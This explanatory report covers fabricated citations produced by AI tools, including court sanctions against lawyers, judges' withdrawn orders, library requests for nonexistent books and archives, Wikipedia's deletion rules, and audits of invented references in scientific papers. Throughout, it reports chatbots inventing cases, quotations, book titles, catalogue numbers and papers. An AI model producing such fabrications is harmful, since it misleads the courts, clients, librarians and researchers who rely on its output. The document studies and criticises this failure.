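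The database must undercount the problem. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track the wider universe of false citations. A case is included only if someone notices the error, the judge thinks it worth mentioning, and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision. A case that settles before the judge reads the brief leaves no entry. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get, but no list is complete even there. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database in early June, compared with 889 that carried a warning on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

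The database also overcounts somewhat. One Maryland dispute has two entries for the same day, and Charlotin's own checking program identified a Kansas entry in which the court had not determined whether the brief contained invented material. He offers that program to lawyers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he told the *ABA Journal*, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

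People without lawyers account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64% of the first 100 entries as involving people who represented themselves, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed incidents. Lee, a barrister, had known of only two or three British cases in February 2025.

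Government lawyers have made the same errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a government lawyer's filing contained invented quotations and misdescribed real cases. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so using search did not prevent the error.

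### From warnings to lost cases

Most courts respond mildly. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database in late January 2026, 18 recorded a warning and only four recorded a fine or an order to pay costs. Fifteen of the 18 warnings went to people without lawyers. Some courts do even less. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". The dissenting judge, who had found "an astonishing number" of false citations, wanted a penalty.

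Fines on lawyers are usually small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, including awards of legal fees as well as fines. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an unchecked brief written largely by AI and for not being forthcoming about it. The court said she would probably have faced a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility.

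Judges also have to decide which lawyers or firms to sanction. A New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

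An order to pay the other side's legal costs can be much more expensive, because the amount depends on how much work the false citations caused. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The largest total Vaquill found for an American lawyer was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. The lawyers deleted the invented cases from their brief but kept the statements of law the cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

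A referral for discipline puts a lawyer's licence at risk. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the cited authorities were all real. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer appealing a client's prison sentence, had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind Westlaw. His main brief still had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". It contained three quotations that did not appear in their sources, and it described one decision as reversing a longer sentence when it had upheld that sentence. These were miscitations with invented quotations, not fabricated citations, but the judges held that this distinction "does not absolve him".

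Howe admitted everything promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The court still removed him from the appeal, refused to pay him for it and sent its opinion to the officials who handle discipline. It also noted that a new lawyer would have to start the briefs again, so Farris had to wait longer for a ruling on his sentence. The outcome seems severe for three quotations, though Howe's public funding and his client's dependence on him help explain it.

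England's leading decision, Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey (2025), dealt with two cases. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man cited five decisions that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either included false citations deliberately or used AI and then denied it. In the other, a solicitor relied on research his client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. It warned that the most serious cases could lead to a police investigation, and told the heads of the legal profession that guidance alone had not been enough.

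Some lawyers have been suspended from practice. A Colorado lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In Lnu v. Blanche, in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill, which summarises both cases, counts 116 American entries in which a lawyer received a professional sanction.

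The most severe response is to decide the case against the side that filed the false citations, as Judge Failla did in February 2026 in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case. Steven Feldman, the lawyer for the defendant Affable, had filed a brief that cited at least 13 non-existent cases and gave false quotations from eight real ones. A lawyer for another defendant noticed the errors and sent him a list. Feldman falsely told the other lawyer that he had already informed the court, and asked him to check the next draft.

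When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself, he replied with a quotation from *Fahrenheit 451* and a passage about the scribes of ancient Assyria. He contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*, and attributed to the *Mata* decision a quotation that does not appear in it. A Google search showed that the words came from a law firm's web article about the case. A few weeks later he submitted another brief, which cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, a decision that did not exist under that citation. He had meant to cite a different *Himmelstein* case, which he and the other lawyers had already cited correctly.

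Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. She also told the plaintiffs' lawyers to apply for fees from Feldman, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*.

A default judgment falls mainly on the client, who probably had no idea what the lawyer was filing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the client's remedy is presumably to sue the lawyer for malpractice. That takes time and money, and the client would normally have to show that a competent defence could have succeeded. Failla imposed the default judgment because Feldman had kept filing fabricated citations after several warnings. A fine might not have stopped him, but removing him from the case would have, and Affable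 could then have found another lawyer.

### Rules for filing

Courts have also tried to stop false citations before anyone relies on them. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies regardless of the tool used, so a lawyer can't avoid it by arguing that a product isn't AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill. Lawyers in US federal courts already vouch for their legal arguments when they sign a filing, under the rule Castel applied in Mata. A separate AI certification therefore adds little legally, though it may remind some lawyers to check their citations.

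Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes another proposal, which would require everyone to attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite. A Montana court went further with one self-represented litigant, ordering him to file paper copies of every authority he cites.

Attaching copies of cited decisions would catch many errors, but the copies can be fabricated too. In Mata, Judge Castel demanded copies, and the lawyers gave him text that ChatGPT had written. Those excerpts were nonsensical enough to be recognizably fake, but a current model could produce a much more convincing opinion. The copies would have to come from an official or commercial database, as the Sixth Circuit required of Howe.

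If a case has a standard citation, looking it up is easier than getting a copy of the decision. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that opens the case a citation belongs to. Entering the citation given for Varghese, an invented decision, would have opened a different case.

### Invented authorities in judges' own orders

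An invented case does more damage when a judge relies on it. In Shahid v. Esaam, a divorce case in Georgia, the trial judge signed an order that cited two non-existent decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as American lawyers often do for judges. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. If she could not have afforded an appeal, the order would probably have stood.

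Judges and their staff can also introduce errors. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes. Neals's ruling misquoted real cases, and Wingate's named people who were not parties and misquoted a state law. Both judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that staff had used AI (ChatGPT in Neals's office, Perplexity in Wingate's) and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. In Charlotin's database, an entry from Andhra Pradesh, India, names a judge as the user of AI and lists four invented decisions.

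The usual safeguards work badly when a judge's order contains invented citations. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look for errors in each other's briefs, but less reason to doubt a judge's citations, and the winning side has an incentive to keep quiet. A judge who withdraws an order doesn't face a fine. Because the order itself is real, a later lawyer could cite it accurately and pass on the invented authority without using a chatbot.

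### How legal databases display fake cases

Even a judge who exposes an invented case puts its name into the legal record. Castel attached the text of Varghese to his ruling in Mata, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. A librarian at the University of North Carolina observed that Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the full text of the false opinion and turned its citations into links. Within a few days, both had replaced the searchable text with an image and added a disclaimer.

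Westlaw puts an editor's note at the top of affected rulings to explain that they discuss unverified citations, probably generated by AI, that are "not attributable to the Court". In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", with a pink warning triangle. It also planned to take readers to the first suspect citation and explain what was wrong with it, such as an invented case name attached to a real but unrelated citation.

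A publisher can't change what a judge wrote, so the false citation stays in the ruling, but it should not link to anything. Both databases have sometimes linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation. This is a serious mistake because a hurried reader would accept a working link to a real judgment as proof that the invented case exists.

These warnings seem to help. By June 2026 other courts had cited Mata more than 260 times, but only one had cited Varghese, as an example of an invented case. This evidence is limited, because Varghese is probably the most famous fake case in American law and few lawyers would now cite it as real. An obscure fake case is more dangerous, because a search for its name will find a real ruling that mentions it, and someone who reads only the search result may take that as confirmation that the case exists. The warnings also appear only on Westlaw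 and Lexis, while many people without lawyers rely on free websites and chatbots.

### Whether penalties deter

For most of the database's history, the number of cases rose steeply while courts imposed penalties, which looked like evidence that the penalties had failed. Robert reports that cases fell in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

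Part of this fall may disappear as more decisions are found. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 counted for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be older decisions, unless the quarterly figure was out of date. Courts also take weeks or months to rule on a faulty brief, so the third-quarter decisions reflect what people filed earlier in the year. Still, the count fell by nearly a fifth from the first quarter to the third, and the drop is probably real, because the use of AI was growing at the same time. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents and judges have also become better at spotting false citations, which should raise the count.

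Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline, and the lawyers' share of cases supports him. Penalties fall mostly on lawyers, while people without lawyers mostly get warnings. If penalties had caused the decline, the lawyers' share should have dropped, but it was about 40% of American cases in early June and 39% in October. Better tools would reduce errors in both groups, which fits these figures more closely. The comparison is rough because the June share is rounded and both totals include cases from all the earlier years.

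Penalties can only deter someone who knows there is a risk. Schwartz testified that he had not imagined ChatGPT could invent a case, and in early 2023 that was at least possible. Ignorance is a poor excuse now, but lawyers who plainly know about the problem still cause it. Feldman discussed Mata in a document that misquoted it. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors in a filing, including inaccurate citations. Opposing lawyers had found the errors, and the firm's own lawyers had not followed its rules for checking AI output. According to Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing invented cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them.

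These lawyers were in a hurry, or trusted a colleague or a product, and probably did not weigh the size of a fine, so a larger one would make little difference. A high chance of being caught might deter them, and that chance has probably risen, because checking an opponent's citations now takes minutes and finding a false one can win a motion. Nobody can measure the effect properly without knowing how many filings use AI and how many of those contain errors. Lawyer Ex Machina mentions a proposal to make American courts report every AI-related penalty to a central office, which would improve the count of penalties but not show how often filings that use AI contain errors. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) argues that the known cases are "a drop in the ocean" of American litigation.

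People without lawyers are harder to deter. They have no licence to lose and may never have heard of Mata, and many use AI because they can't afford a lawyer. A heavy fine could put them off bringing a good claim. Automatically checking citations when a document arrives, and returning it with a list of those the court can't find, would probably work better for them than any penalty.

Penalties seem useful after an error comes to light, because a firm that knows candour may reduce them has a good reason to correct the mistake quickly. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits both wrote that candour might have earned the lawyers a lighter penalty, and the lawyers in Mata could have avoided much of their trouble with one honest letter.

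The correction has to be genuine, though. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted that an AI tool had put false quotations in a brief and filed a new version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Hicks summarises tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Those cases exist, so a search for the citation would find nothing wrong. As fabricated citations become rarer, judges may have to spend more of their time on errors they can find only by reading the cited case.

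## Requests to libraries and archives for works that do not exist

When a reader asks for a book or letter that a chatbot invented, library staff can spend hours looking for it. They can't demand a copy from the reader the way a judge can order a lawyer to produce the cases in a brief. Most readers also ask in good faith, so the staff have to do the searching.

### The Red Cross notice

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs some of the world's most used research archives. In late 2025, it posted an *Important notice* warning that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even "platforms that have never existed". In the *Scientific American* article *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano names two such inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian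 Digital Repository.

Some invented archival references are easier to expose than others. A reader who searches the ICRC's online catalogue for an invented catalogue number should find nothing. If a chatbot attaches an invented description to a real number, though, the catalogue entry may be too brief to reveal the error, and someone then has to open the file. If the repository itself is invented, the reader can't ask its staff and will probably write to the ICRC instead.

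The ICRC advises researchers to start with its online catalogue, where they can browse the inventories and contact an archivist, or with published scholarship that cites its records. Such scholarship is useful because historians have normally read the files they cite, although this is a less safe assumption for work from the last few years.

Some AI models do decline requests, contrary to the notice's claim that generative AI tools "always produce an answer" and cannot indicate that no information exists. Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half the requests in the test by Topaz and colleagues, and most assistants can now search the web. But a reader usually can't tell whether a model should have declined, so the notice's advice to check the catalogue still makes sense.

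The notice also says that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information", because the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented it. The ICRC suggests looking into the "administrative history" of the reference, which presumably means finding out which office created the file and how that office numbered its records, since a plausible number may not belong to any series the office kept.

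Real files can also be unavailable for ordinary reasons. The ICRC sends some series to an outside company for digitization, and readers can't consult the originals until the files come back, though some series are also on microfilm. That explanation may do little to reassure a reader who already suspects a cover-up.

It is unclear how often readers accuse librarians of hiding books. The headline of Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* suggests that the accusation is common, but the article gives no example of it. It does report that some readers don't believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist. beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, a long excerpt from a 404 Media report, has similar evidence from Alison Macrina, who runs the Library Freedom Project. In early results from her survey, librarians described readers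 who became defensive when staff questioned a chatbot's recommendations.

### The Library of Virginia's 15%

The most widely repeated figure on these requests comes from Sarah Falls, chief of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia. She told Vergano that the library estimates 15% of its emailed reference questions are now "ChatGPT-generated", and that some of these include fabricated citations.

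The 15% therefore refers to emailed questions that a chatbot wrote, not to requests for works that don't exist. Someone might use ChatGPT to write an email about a real land deed. The library gave no figure for the share of emails that ask for a fabricated work, but it must be smaller unless every chatbot-written email asks for one.

Later reports stated this less precisely. Paul's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI* applied the 15% to all the library's reference questions, including those asked in person or by phone. Gizmodo kept the restriction to email but changed "some" to "often", and Futurism's wording suggests that all the chatbot-written questions contain fabricated sources.

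Even the original figure is rough. Vergano's article doesn't explain how the staff recognised an email as a chatbot's work. Unless the sender admitted it, the staff probably judged by the style, and a person's stiff writing can look like a chatbot's.

### The summer reading list

Some readers ask for invented books without ever having used a chatbot. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a "Summer reading list for 2025" with 15 titles, only five of them real. The others were attributed to well-known novelists. KPBS (2025) reports that Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly her first climate novel. Percival Everett, who had just won the Pulitzer Prize for fiction, never wrote *The Rainmakers*, about a future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books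 That Don't Exist* mentions *The Last Algorithm*, credited to Andy Weir, about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious. Min Jin Lee announced that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing it, according to PEN America.

The invented books all sound like something their named authors might write, and the *Guardian* reporter found the invented article believable for the same reason. The five real books came at the end of the list, and CBS News points out that none was new. One was Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, from 1954. This is roughly what one would expect, because models working from memory are generally better at naming famous older works than recent ones.

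The list was part of "Heat Index", a 64-page supplement that both papers had bought from King Features, a content distributor owned by Hearst. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, told Fortune (2025) that he had used AI for research and not checked the results, which he called "a really stupid error on my part". Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, had reviewed the supplement either. Its spokesman said the company had not usually reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher (quoted in Willison, 2025).

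King Features dropped Buscaglia because he had not disclosed his use of AI. The *Sun-Times* replaced the supplement in its electronic edition with a letter from Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, who published an apology on 29 May, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. eWeek reports that *The Atlantic* found invented experts and quotations in parts of the supplement other than the book list.

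Over the summer, people asked for the books at libraries. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that he had been getting requests for non-existent books since late 2022, but that the problem grew when several readers wanted the same invented titles from the list. This is one librarian's account, without numbers. Still, it shows a weakness in first asking readers whether they got a title from a chatbot, since these readers could truthfully answer that they had seen it in the newspaper.

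### How a librarian tests a doubtful reference

Librarians have always received bad references, but nearly all of them referred to a real work. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, recalls "O. Uplavici", an author who never existed. In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava published a paper in Czech called "About Dysentery", and somebody who couldn't read Czech mistook the title for the author's name, an error that was not corrected until 1938. Emilia Marcyk, head of reference at Michigan State University's libraries, told WKAR (*Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, 2026) that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that any citation a reader sent her was to a work that existed, even if it was hard to get.

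Requests for works that do not exist can now waste a lot of librarians' time. In 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article from the 1970s. Rebecca Schneider, then a senior reference librarian there, described the search (Library of Virginia, 2023). Her colleague Dave Grabarek had already checked the printed and digital versions of the journal and the online indexes. Schneider repeated his search, then tried JSTOR, a large database of academic articles, and WorldCat, a combined catalogue of libraries around the world. She also read the endnotes of the author's other books while Grabarek went through old printed indexes.

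The search continued because the citation looked plausible. Its journal, issue and date matched a real publication, and the author was a noted historian of American law. Schneider carefully read the one page that cited the article only after this. It was a 300-word history piece on a news aggregator website. The piece was repetitive, its last paragraph barely connected to the rest, and it reminded her of samples from ChatGPT. Two of the three scholarly works it listed did not exist. Schneider wrote that she should have started with that page.

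Her evidence that ChatGPT wrote the piece is circumstantial, since nobody admitted it. When she asked ChatGPT for an article about the singer Ella Fitzgerald with citations, two of the four works it cited were fabricated. Of the other two, one had the wrong publisher and one attributed a children's book title to the wrong author. But the evidence that the law article doesn't exist comes from the library searches, and it would be just as strong if a person had invented the article.

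Librarians' accounts don't all describe the same procedure, but together they suggest a sensible order:

1. Ask where the reader found the reference, and read that page if there is one. Two other invented works in the same list are a strong hint.
2. Search the web for the exact title. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, guidance for a Canadian library chat service, recommends doing this for simple requests before spending time in library systems. Google Scholar can help too, but Ojala warns that fabricated citations also appear there, because it can list a work merely because other papers cite it.
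3. For a book, search the library's own catalogue and then WorldCat, as Kristan does. The title and the author both have to match, because an invented book may share its title with somebody else's real one.
4. For an article, open the cited issue and look at the cited pages. If another article occupies them, the reference is wrong, though the work may still exist elsewhere.
5. Check the author's list of publications and the indexes for the subject, in case the reference is corrupted and the real work is in another journal or year.
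6. Tell the reader where the search looked and what it found.

The last step needs careful wording, because a failed search shows only that no match was found. Marcyk told WKAR that she can't definitively prove an article doesn't exist. She can, however, show a reader where a real one would be and explain that it isn't there. The reader can then repeat the search without having to trust her.

Kristan also notes that WorldCat may not include zines (small home-made magazines), broadcasts or other ephemeral material, so a missing entry is suspicious mainly when the item is supposed to be an ordinary book. Kristan adds that a title that does exist can still be an AI-generated book, because people sell these through services such as Kindle Direct Publishing.

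### Why manuscripts are harder to rule out

Falls told Vergano that her staff find it much harder to rule out the existence of a unique document, such as a letter or diary, than that of a published work. A published novel exists in thousands of copies, and libraries, shops and reviewers leave records of it, but the only copy of a letter may be in an archive box, and the catalogue often describes the box without listing every sheet inside it.

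A failed catalogue search can be much stronger evidence of fabrication for a novel than for a letter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a library gets 200 requests for novels, half of them real and half fabricated, and WorldCat lists 99% of the real ones. Searches will fail for one real novel and 100 fabricated ones, so a novel that can't be found has only about a 1% chance of being real. Suppose instead that the 200 requests are for letters, again half of them real, and the catalogue lists only 30% of the real letters individually. Searches will fail for 70 real letters and 100 fabricated ones, so a letter that can't be found still has about a 41% chance of being real.

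An archivist can quickly reject a fabricated reference with an impossible catalogue number. If the number happens to match a real box, the archivist has to search it, which can take far longer, and failing to find the document doesn't rule out that someone put it back in the wrong place. A newspaper can at least search its own list of deleted stories, but few archives could list every sheet of paper they have ever held.

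### Workload and new limits

Falls told Vergano that the Library of Virginia would start asking researchers to check their sources before sending a request and to disclose any that came from AI. It would probably also tell them that staff must limit the time they spend verifying information.

Asking readers to disclose where a reference came from seems easy, and it would save staff from starting a long search on a false assumption. But it works only if readers know the origin, and the people with the newspaper list did not. A time limit has a more serious drawback. Requests for real but badly catalogued manuscripts are among those that take longest, so a strict limit would also cut off some of the searches that most need an archivist's help.

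Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem continues but doesn't show how large it is. Ojala had expected requests for non-existent articles to fall as people learned about the problem, but wrote in the March/April issue of *Computers in Libraries* that "the requests keep coming". Jinio and Lastimosa analysed 19 Reddit comments that library workers posted in April 2026 and concluded, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, that reference work was shifting towards "verification and repair". The researchers had started the discussions themselves, and people with a bad experience are more likely to reply, so the study can show what library workers complain about but not how much time they lose.

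A larger survey might help. Edwards (2025), in *Call for Participation*, passed on an invitation from the State University of New York at Brockport for academic library workers to describe their experience with requests for "ghost" articles. Such a survey depends on people's memories, so a better measure would be a simple log of how many requests each library receives, how many it can't match to a work, and how many minutes it spends on them.

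### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also have to check references, but unlike librarians, they can delete the text. In August 2025 they adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets an administrator immediately delete AI-generated pages that no human has reviewed. Deletion normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*.

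The rule accepts only the most objective evidence. According to Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing, the three qualifying signs are references to works that don't exist, references that make no sense for the subject, and text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about". A promotional tone or words that chatbots often use are not enough, which is sensible because people write that way too.

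A non-existent reference is good evidence that nobody checked a page, but it doesn't prove that AI wrote the page. A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily editors can confuse an unchecked page with an AI-written one. *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (Polygnotus, 2026) describes how a Wikipedia editor searched Wikipedia for the titles of the papers with PubMed numbers 1 to 1000, then had Claude remove citations that might be relevant to the articles they appeared in. Hundreds of articles were left. The article on Arctic char, a fish, cited a paper about lorazepam and sexual disorders, and the list of Chicago's tallest buildings cited one about chloroplasts.

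Polygnotus blamed ChatGPT, but other editors checked when some of the references had been added and found two that predated it, one from 2019 in an article on air pollution in Delhi and one from 2020 in a list of Disney television films. The article on Vivian Hunt, a business executive, cited every PubMed paper numbered 11 to 17 and 38 to 43. Those look like footnote numbers, so perhaps someone copied text with its footnotes and a program treated each number as a PubMed ID. This is a guess, but it would explain the pattern without any AI.

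One editor replied that the list confirmed a long-held suspicion that some pages deleted under G15 were not AI-generated, and asked whether that mattered. It probably doesn't matter for the encyclopedia, since a page with nonsensical references should be deleted whoever wrote it, but it matters to anyone using G15 deletions to measure how much AI text Wikipedia receives.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with a few exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). People may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own.

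Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content goes further. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they can, under certain conditions, undo a whole series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. Anyone can restore the text, but they must first check all of it, including its sources. This will remove some accurate work, and an obscure but correct reference may never be restored because no volunteer is willing to check it. But otherwise volunteers would spend hours checking references that a chatbot wrote in seconds, and a wrong removal on Wikipedia is at least easy to reverse.

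In September 2026 Wikipedia also introduced a filter that flags citations that may have come from AI, and a warning for people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. The warning should catch careless copying, but typing a fabricated citation by hand won't trigger it.

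## Fabricated references in scientific papers

In May 2026 two research teams published large audits of the references in scientific papers. One estimated that papers from 2025 contained about 147,000 fabricated references. The other found only 4,046 in more than three years of medical papers. The counts differ mostly because the second team checked only references that carried a PubMed number, and an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own. Both teams found a sharp rise from mid-2024.

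### How Zhao's team counted

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints (papers posted before peer review). arXiv mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers social science and law. The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of published medical and biological articles, and the team took a random 10% of its recent papers.

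The team searched for references by title, so it left out the 18.2% that had none, according to the audit's *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Software looked for the others in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work, and allowed small differences such as a missing subtitle or up to three wrong characters. It found 95.1%. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic material, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. The software had also misread some titles, so the model extracted them again, and a second search cut the share to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and accepted those for which it had the paper itself or showed at least three citations of the title.

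Even this search misses some real works because no database covers every journal, so the team didn't treat every unmatched reference as fabricated. The share of unmatched references was low and fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The team took that earlier share as the normal rate of error and counted only the excess above it as fabricated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.3% of a collection's references were unmatched in late 2022 and 0.7% are unmatched now. The estimated fabrication rate is the difference, 0.4%, so an unmatched reference now has a four in seven chance of being fabricated. The method can estimate how many references are fabricated but can't identify which ones.

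It also assumes that ordinary errors have not become more common since 2022, though they might have if, for example, authors now cite more new papers that the databases have not yet indexed. The team adjusted for changes in which journals authors cite. In a small check of the most important assumption, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. The share that didn't exist was roughly what the method predicted.

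| Collection | Estimated fabrication rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An arXiv paper in the audit has about 30 references on average, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one fabricated reference for every eight or nine papers. SSRN's rate is much higher, but it is based on the fewest references, about 40,000 that month judging by the two figures in its row. The PubMed Central count must have been scaled up from the 10% sample, because that sample is too small to contain that many.

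The total of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a forecast. The data end in August, so the team fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly estimates to fill in the rest of the year. The forecast seems reasonable for medical papers, since the other audit found that the rate of fabricated references in them was still rising in early 2026.

The team calls its estimate conservative, and the matching rules support that. A fabricated title passes as real once Google Scholar shows three citations of it. In the PubMed Central sample, the team also ignored references to any journal that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. They did this to avoid counting real articles in obscure foreign-language journals as fabricated, but the rule must also exclude articles credited to journals that a model invented.

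The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly good. The team used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much each field uses AI for writing. Fields with more AI use had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more AI use.

The timing is harder to explain, because the steepest rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, according to the other audit. That can't fully explain the delay, since preprints appear soon after submission and the rise on arXiv and bioRxiv began at the same time. Zhao's team suggests that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI research assistants that search the web and compile references automatically. Researchers may also have used chatbots only to polish their English at first, and trusted them with references later.

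### Who cites invented papers, and who gets the credit

To find out who cites fabricated works, Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with papers from the same month and field that had none. They looked at the last author, who in many sciences is the senior researcher. On arXiv and bioRxiv, last authors who cited fabricated works had published about 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those in the comparison group. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated citations, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

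By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. The paper suggests that language models may have helped inexperienced or careless researchers produce many more papers. This is plausible, but the closing gap is weak evidence for it. A group with many newcomers would show the same pattern even without AI, because someone who started publishing in 2023 has no earlier papers and a normal number in 2025.

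The team also studied the author names in fabricated references on arXiv. These names were 22.2% less likely than names in real references to match any existing researcher. When they matched, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. The fabricated references' names were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be male. This fits the idea that models tend to produce names that appear often in their training data, as with the three real psychologists credited with the invented Schleider article.

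Part of the difference could come from common names, though. The team identified each author by collecting all papers under that name and keeping those close in subject to the citing paper. If a fabricated reference names Wei Chen as an author, this method may combine several real Wei Chens in the same field into one very productive researcher. The subject filter reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

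In papers that contained fabricated references, the real references also favoured prominent authors. The real ones matter more because a reference to a nonexistent paper does little for anyone's career. If chatbots suggested the real references too, they may be directing credit to people who already have plenty. But inexperienced authors might cite the best-known names even without chatbots.

### What moderators and reviewers miss

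Most of the affected papers contain only a few fabricated references among many real ones. Over the audit period, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. PubMed Central showed the same pattern. SSRN was a partial exception, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. An editor who looks only for papers full of bad references would therefore miss most of the affected papers.

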